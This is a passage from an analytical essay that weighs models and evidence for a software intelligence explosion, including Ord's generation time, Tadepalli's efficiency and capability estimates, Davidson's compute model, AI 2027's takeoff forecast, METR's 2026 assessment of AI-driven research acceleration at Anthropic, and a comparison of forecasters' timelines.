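Human-written text is running short, and Chan and colleagues add that human experts may struggle to provide useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. Rewarding models for correct answers gets around both problems in programming and mathematics. It also suits AI research quite well, because a program can test a change and measure whether the model improved. In biology, checking an answer may require an experiment that takes weeks. A shortage of data might therefore slow AI research only a little, but have more effect on the step from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, which must also master fields like biology.

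Work that AI can't yet do also limits the pace. If people still have to do 5 percent of the research and it takes them as long as before, the whole process can speed up at most 20-fold, however quickly AI does the rest. If the human share falls to 1 percent, the limit rises to 100-fold. The pace therefore depends on how fast that share shrinks. Chan and colleagues report that in a model by Davidson and colleagues, which covers both chips and software, fast enough automation can in principle set off an explosion even though some tasks are hard to automate. But nobody has good data on which tasks will be left or how much they will slow research.

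Finally, the largest training runs can take three months or more, and thinking faster does not shorten them. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies that better algorithms have made both training runs and experiments more efficient, so companies could keep shortening them. A company can also improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again. Both points are reasonable, but if a company uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run, it can't also use that gain to make the model better. Cutting a three-month run to nine days with the same chips and the same result requires software ten times as efficient, which means more than three doublings of efficiency that add nothing to the model's abilities.

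### How long one round of improvement takes

A company trains an AI model, uses it for research, and later trains a better one. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the length of one such round the generation time. The simple model leaves it out by assuming that AI improves itself at every instant, and Ord shows that including it changes the mathematics.

A finite number of rounds can only produce a finite improvement, however much AI improves in each one. For the curve to reach infinity by some date, infinitely many rounds have to fit in before that date, so the length of each round must shrink toward zero fast enough. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into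 four years. If every round takes at least a month, the curve can't reach infinity by any date, even if AI improves by a larger factor each time.

This is useful in practice, even though hardly anyone expected a real infinity, because it identifies one place where the acceleration could stop. Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortens the rounds, settle at a fast but steady percentage rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and then level off as the software approaches some limit. That limit might be well below perfect intelligence, because neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data may have limits of their own.

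A steady rate can still be extremely fast. If each round takes a month and doubles the software's efficiency, efficiency grows 4,096-fold in a year, compared with about sixfold at the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use for today. Ord stresses that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year and many of the dangers of an explosion.

Ord also shows how little a short run of data can settle. If some measure of AI grew by 10 percent one month, then 20, then 30, people would probably announce an intelligence explosion, but growth rates that rise in this way never lead to infinity. Whether the curve does so depends on its whole future course, and no measurement over a limited period can establish that. The choice of measure matters as well. An infinite METR time horizon would only mean that an AI does the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect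 reliability at any length, and such an AI could still be bad at learning new things. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, but it is above 1 in exactly the same cases as λ/β.)

### Efficiency and capability

When A measures efficiency, the simple model describes an explosion in the number of AI researchers rather than in their intelligence. It therefore implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Under the model, a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

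Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing yields on those tasks. Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves, AI does its tasks ever faster, but the research is held up by the tasks that only humans can do. Improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more tasks without increasing the AI workforce.

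Tadepalli calculates the efficiency figure by dividing the yearly growth in software efficiency (0.92 in logarithmic terms) by the growth in research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. The capability figure uses METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. AI can take over more research as the horizon grows, and each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that only humans could do before. Tadepalli then removes the part of the trend that came from more computing power, which gives a capability figure of 3.45.

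Both central estimates are above 1, but their 95 percent ranges run from 0.45 to 2.52 and from 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs, both conditions held in 49 percent of them. That figure depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence, so Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The more reliable finding is that efficiency is usually the weaker of the two, with the lower value in 80 percent of the draws.

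The efficiency estimate depends heavily on which measurement of growth goes into it, and Tadepalli pooled four. Falling prices for models of a fixed quality imply growth of 1.17 a year, which alone would make the estimate 1.36. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the gains that do not depend on scale are only 0.09 a year, which alone would make it 0.10, far too low for an explosion. Knowing the true growth rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the result, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

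The model leaves out the chips that experiments need, so it doesn't address the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied. It also treats an AI that chooses experiments better than any human as merely more efficient, although some forecasters expect this skill to matter most. Because some human work always remains in the model, it can't describe what happens after full automation.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

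Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy models the effective compute of the largest training run and assumes that AI can do more of the world's cognitive tasks as it grows. As AI becomes more useful, companies spend more on chips, and AI does a growing share of the work on both chips and software, so effective compute grows faster still. According to a commenter's summary under *The AI explosion might never happen*, Davidson expects AI to contribute to AI research somewhat before it contributes to the wider economy. In this model, the acceleration starts long before full automation and depends on chips as well as software.

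Suppose AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to do all cognitive tasks as it needs to do 20 percent of them. At the recent growth rate of about 13-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's figures, closing that gap takes 3.6 years. If AI's own contribution doubles the growth rate halfway through, it takes 2.7 years. Davidson's median estimate was three years.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the gap, which nobody has measured. Without any help from AI, crossing a gap of 100 instead of 10,000 takes 1.8 years, and crossing a gap of 100 million takes about seven years.

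### AI 2027's division

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one level of AI to the next without AI's help or more chips, then divides that time by how much AI would speed them up. It does not use effective compute.

Their starting point is a "superhuman coder," which does the programming for AI research as well as the best human but much faster and more cheaply. The next level is an AI that does the whole job of the best AI researcher, also much faster and more cheaply. They thought humans alone would need about four years to get from one to the other. With a constant fivefold speed-up, that work takes about ten months. But they expected the speed-up to rise from 5 to 25 as the AI improves. If it rises steadily in percentage terms, the work takes about five months.

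| Step | Human-only time | Speed-up, start to end | Median calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years |

The calendar times come from their simulation, which also includes a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Altogether, 118 years of human work take about a year.

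The method makes it easy to see where people disagree, but almost every number in it is a judgment. The fivefold speed-up assumes that AI makes coding about 100 times as fast. Research speeds up much less than coding because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the 25-fold speed-up in three ways. First, they listed all the ways AI could help and multiplied them together, which gave 417, a figure they rejected as too high. Second, they imagined every researcher working 30 times as fast, with only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Informal polls suggested that this shortage would cut progress to about 22 percent of the 30-fold rate, a speed-up of about 7. Adjusting for having more researchers, all as good as the best but too similar to one another, raised the figure to 26. Third, they used a small survey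 of people from AI companies, which led to 24.

Those estimates draw on human researchers' experience, but nobody has experience with a 250-fold or 2,000-fold speed-up. The time humans alone would need for the last step has an 80 percent range from 2.4 years to a million years, and the forecast date for superintelligence ranges from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuition, and the AI Futures Project published a new model to replace it.

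If limited computing power caps the speed-up at 30-fold, as in Davidson's example, the 95 years alone take more than three calendar years, and the whole path takes a little over four years instead of one. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to avoid such a limit by becoming much better than people at choosing experiments, and they see room for at least a thousandfold improvement from that skill alone. Their view conflicts with Davidson's, because his figure already assumes an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers.

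*State of play of AI progress* instead predicts that over the next few years, AI will become about 95 percent reliable at many things that used to work 1 to 5 percent of the time, rather than superhuman at a few narrow tasks. Software engineering would still have largely the same constraints as today. If so, the first step in the table may take much longer than a few months, because AI that is fairly good at everything would not yet outperform the best researchers at any task.

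### Naam's doubts and Patel's answers

In September 2026 the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam made a skeptical case about AI self-improvement in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). Noah Smith, who published it on his blog, says in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) that it concludes an explosion is not imminent. This is mainly a claim about timing, and it fits with the large gap Naam found between METR's time horizons and those on real work inside AI companies.

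Shorter horizons on real work mean full automation is further off, but they don't show what would happen afterwards. In Tadepalli's model, only the horizon's growth rate matters, not its level. The slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon is more of a problem for people who expect an explosion. But if the horizon on real research grew only half as fast as METR's, Tadepalli's capability figure would still be about 1.7. Naam's data therefore support a later start more than a slow takeoff.

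The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reached the opposite conclusion in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Eleven days later, he responded to readers' objections in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). One reader, who uses AI at work every day, had seen nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. But he thinks AI research resembles mathematics, in that researchers can often measure whether they have succeeded. An AI good only at AI research could then build successors that are better at everything. He expects such AI to make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

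Another critic, Cindy Wu, objected that the hard part is turning a vague idea such as "good judgment" into a measure that a model can't cheat on, and then finding data to train for it. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as the loss on text that the model has not seen. Others could include how fast an AI masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether an AI trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also said that he and Jerry Han had found that improvements in training text came mostly from better filtering and synthetic text, work that AI researchers do without being experts in anything else.

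Patel's point about data weakens the case that a shortage of experts would hold AI back. The loss is a less convincing measure, since o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o at almost the same loss. Patel is more convincing when he says that general methods often spread beyond the task they were made for. Researchers invented the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, to improve machine translation. But his own example of video editing shows that after six years of general methods, AI still can't do some ordinary jobs.

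GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so Patel expects about six years of progress in one. By Epoch AI's figures, roughly 60 percent of the earlier progress came from larger training runs. If those keep growing at their usual rate that year, they will supply about a tenth of the six years' progress, and software will have to improve about 14 times as fast as it used to. Davidson's 30-fold limit allows this, but it is impossible if σ is as low as 0.5, because no number of AI researchers could then more than double the pace without more chips.

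## How fast AI progress is accelerating in late 2026, and what forecasters conclude

If AI is already speeding up AI research, the companies that use it most should be improving their models faster than they used to. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the companies do much of the work with models they haven't released. From August to October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and the result led some forecasters to move their predicted dates for superhuman AI about a year earlier.

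### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, although it got free use of Anthropic's models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the evaluators saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them. They dated each unreleased model by the day most employees got access to it, so they could place it on the same timeline as the public models.

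The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures from METR's chart. Anthropic's best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast.

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main analysis gave a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. It says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. These estimates are all for well-specified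 tasks.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up. It thinks other causes played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. AI still can't make major contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life." METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

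Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for the 80 percent. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Its public statements had also been less alarming than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

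### Other explanations for the speed-up

One rival explanation, from nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic just scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, since a company can move computing power from text prediction to reinforcement learning without the total growing any faster. But METR did see Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, so it was in a better position to judge than its readers are.

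Another possibility is a jump. In 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that the data fit quite well if scores jumped when Mythos arrived and then rose 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump alone does not fit. Someone who looked only at public models could still have believed in one, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, but the scores of unreleased models kept rising afterwards. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI improving AI.)

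If Anthropic was catching up on reinforcement learning, its score should keep rising by about 29 points a year, or more slowly once it has caught up. If AI is doing more and more of the research, the yearly gain should grow. But Anthropic's tests are becoming too easy for its best models, so future scores may not show clearly which explanation is right.

### How much faster researchers would have to work

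If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) works out the size of that speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. Only the software has sped up, so it has to be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before.
2. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as time to think. If the two matter equally, multiplying the researchers' speed by four only doubles the pace of software progress. Researchers therefore have to work 4 to 9 times as fast.
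3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that researchers now have to work about 10 times as fast.

She means that each researcher would do everything ten times as fast, as if they lived through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is worth much more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

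The second step matters most. If researchers count for a third instead of half, in line with their share of research spending, the range of 4 to 9 becomes 8 to 27. If AI is the main cause of the speed-up, METR's estimate is also some evidence against the strictest version of the chip bottleneck, which limits the gain from extra researchers to a doubling.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, close to Cotra's figure. Self-reports can be badly wrong, though. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) instead used the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa inferred that coding agents had more than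 doubled researchers' output. This is well below 10, but it is a minimum, covers only coding agents, and describes a period several months earlier.

Choosing experiments better would help with the shortage of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill, often called research taste, on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text. The AI being tested proposes experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the AI interprets the results. The researchers also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The experts and the AIs all used the same coding agent and had the same limits on time and computing power.

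Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. AI's efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, so at that time, less than a year earlier, the best model was probably only about a quarter as efficient as those experts.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected AI to get around the chip bottleneck in this way, but had to guess how good it would become at doing so. TasteVal's results support their expectation, but the test has limits. Only a few experts attempted each task, so the best of them was probably not among the best in the world. Someone who designs efficient experiments within a test's budget may do less well with ideas that only work in very large models. TasteVal also leaves out choosing which problem to work on, which is a large part of research.

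### How the AI Futures Project used the result

The AI Futures Project had used a model to forecast when a company would have a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI that the company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The project ran the model many times with different assumptions, and each run gave a date for that milestone and estimated how much AI was speeding up progress along the way.

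Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures that AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast, since 80 percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72. In August, less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was less than 4 percent under even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's.

They then discarded the runs that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This applies Bayes' rule by simulation, because only assumptions that could have produced METR's estimate affect the result. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because progress in the remaining runs accelerated less sharply.

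The project also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's help per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
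| Model runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods are far from independent. Most of them rely on Anthropic's data or on the recent pace of progress. If Anthropic's speed-up turns out to be temporary, several of the dates will be wrong. The project's members concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

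Such forecasts depend heavily on early measurements. A speed-up of 1 means that AI adds nothing, so the part to extrapolate is the speed-up minus 1. Lifland and colleagues used this method for programming in August. If the speed-up rose from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November, the part above 1 grew 3.5-fold in six months. After another year of growth at that rate, AI would make progress 9.6 times as fast. If the May speed-up was really 1.4, the same method gives only 3.1 times as fast. Nobody measured the May speed-up precisely enough to tell whether it was 1.2 or 1.4.

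### The project's earlier revisions

The project's forecasts have moved both earlier and later. The table shows the forecasts since 2022 from Kokotajlo, whose dates are usually the earliest in the group.

| When | Milestone | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to January 2025 | AGI | 2027 |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 |
| Around the end of 2025 | AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers | Late 2029 |
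| April 2026 | Same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but the forecasts clearly moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo attributed the first delay mainly to an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work, and thought an apparent slowdown in pretraining had also shaped his intuitions. By April 2026, coding agents had improved faster than the project expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues shortened their estimates of how long METR's time horizon takes to double, and Kokotajlo's own estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4.

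When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, its lead author, Kokotajlo, already had a median forecast of 2028. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that his median had moved while the team was writing, but that 2027 was still his single most likely year. The other members had later medians, and the post suggests reading the scenario as roughly an 80th percentile case for speed. People who later mocked or praised 2027 as the team's prediction were often judging a forecast the team hadn't made.

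The revisions are reassuring in one way, since these forecasters evidently also respond to evidence against short timelines. But within two years, Kokotajlo moved his date almost three years later and then about two years earlier, so the 2027 date will probably change again.

AI is also, oddly, ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on one measure and behind it on others. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and in July they raised this to about 75 percent. But by METR's estimate, the speed-up of research from AI is five months ahead of the scenario. If both are right, AI helps with research at a lower level of ability than the project had assumed, and the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would come sooner. Or METR's figure may be too high.

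### Why this surprise is better evidence than GPT-3

Most people who were amazed by GPT-3 had no written forecast of what it would do, and no model connecting arithmetic or essay writing to the date of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project had a probability for the research speed-up and a model connecting it to that date. In the model, how much AI speeds up research largely determines when AI takes over the research. Runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up reach a superhuman AI researcher much earlier than the others, so observing such a speed-up has to move the forecast earlier.

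At least one other forecaster had said in advance what evidence would change their timelines. Anthropic had suggested that Mythos made its employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called this very unlikely, but committed to radically shorter timelines if it turned out to be true. Cotra's figure of 10 is well above that fourfold increase.

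The weakest part of the project's calculation is that it treats 1.7 as exact by keeping only the matching runs. Suppose a forecaster trusts the August model, which gives a 4 percent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7, and thinks METR was 20 times as likely to report what it did if the speed-up is that large than if it is smaller. The odds of a speed-up that large then rise from 1:24 to 20:24, a probability of 45 percent. So even with strong evidence, this forecaster would still think the true speed-up is probably below 1.7.

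Few people should have trusted the model that much, however. If there was a 30 percent chance that it was wrong, and a 30 percent chance of such a speed-up in that case, the starting probability was about 12 percent, and the same evidence raises it to 73 percent. But this calculation assumes that the model may be wrong, and the February 2027 date comes from applying that same model to the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion. The runs that survived the filter came from the extreme end of the model's predicted range, and they may have matched METR's estimate for the wrong reasons.

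All the new evidence also comes from one company, Anthropic, and Naam found very different results at OpenAI. Extrapolating from tests gives the best models in September an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam calculated that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate from its own research work, which was about 12 minutes. Naam's critics reply that Anthropic may be far ahead, or that some of OpenAI's internal tasks may be impossible. The second reply has some force, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect AI could not succeed more than 80 percent of the time. Anthropic could settle part of this dispute by publishing data as detailed as OpenAI's.

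Mowshowitz complains that people should not have been so surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a factor of at least 1.5, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was accelerating their work. Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly and wrote that anyone who had to change theirs a lot must have made a mistake earlier.

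That criticism is fair to people who had ignored the companies' statements altogether, but less fair to those who had only discounted them. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives a company a reason to make its technology sound powerful. An outside check was therefore useful, even with most of the evidence blacked out. Greenblatt may not have been very wrong either. If the right overall figure is 1.4 instead of 1.9, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the gain, AI is making progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the top of Greenblatt's range.

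### The range of forecasts

Cotra's essay includes the earliest date. She writes that if AI's help with research keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. She presents this as an implication of the trend, not as her own median forecast.

As of November 13, Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because of how fast AI advanced in mathematics. Two weeks later, in a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

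Paul Christiano's best-known forecasts are from 2023, so they predate all the evidence in this section. He estimated a 15 percent chance by 2030, and a 40 percent chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures most of a star's energy. Building one would take much more capability than matching human experts.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the most cautious. It forecast when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The panel answered before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's report.

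| Who | Target | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Superintelligence | Within a year, if the acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Patel | As good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Better than any expert, through an intelligence explosion | 20% before 2029 |
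| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Christiano (2023) | Able to build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | Median 2047 |
| Panel's experts | Same | Median 2050 |

Forecasts of takeoff length differ even more. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median machine learning researcher gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions" within 30 years of human-level AI, and about an even chance that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly right. Davidson's best guess was that superintelligence would follow AGI in less than a year. Combining the researchers' 2047 median for human-level AI with their views on takeoff would put superintelligence in roughly the 2070s.

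Christiano has long expected a gradual takeoff, which he defined in 2018 as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and the world economy is growing at about 3 percent. If superintelligence arrives by 2028 and quickly transforms the economy, there will be no time for the four-year doubling to happen first. It could still happen first if companies took years to put superintelligence to use.

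### Where the forecasters disagree

The difference in targets doesn't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project's forecast and the panel's. The panel's target is easier, since AI only has to beat the 90th percentile of professionals and not the top experts, yet the panel's median is more than twenty years later. If both groups had forecast the same target, their forecasts would have been even further apart.

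The rate of progress explains more of the gap. If the panel's experts assumed that AI would progress half as fast as it really will, correcting for this would halve their wait from 24 years to 12, moving their forecast from 2050 to 2038 and closing about half the gap. But we don't know how they arrived at 2050, and some may have picked a year that sounded distant without thinking about rates. The rest of the gap probably comes from how much each group expects AI research to speed itself up, and from how much the panel worried about occupations where AI improves slowly.

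Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree less than their medians suggest. Erdil gives a 20 percent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029, while the project gives 35 to 65 percent before 2028. The project's odds are about 2 to 7 times his, and the gap is somewhat larger because his estimate covers an extra year. A few strong pieces of evidence could close a gap of that size. Erdil's median is so much later because he expects full automation to take a long time if the explosion does not happen soon. The project's members would presumably also give much later dates if they were sure there would be no explosion.

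The feedback from AI research matters less for reaching a superhuman AI researcher than for what comes after. Even if AI's help stops growing, the project's straight-line extrapolation of research taste still puts that first milestone in 2027. People who reject that date mostly have to argue that the recent rate won't last, or that good taste on small, well-defined experiments is too low a standard. But going from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence within months, which the project thinks quite possible, requires strong feedback. Patel leaves about two years between AI that matches the best AI researchers and AI that matches the best experts in every field, so he also relies on feedback, but a weaker form.
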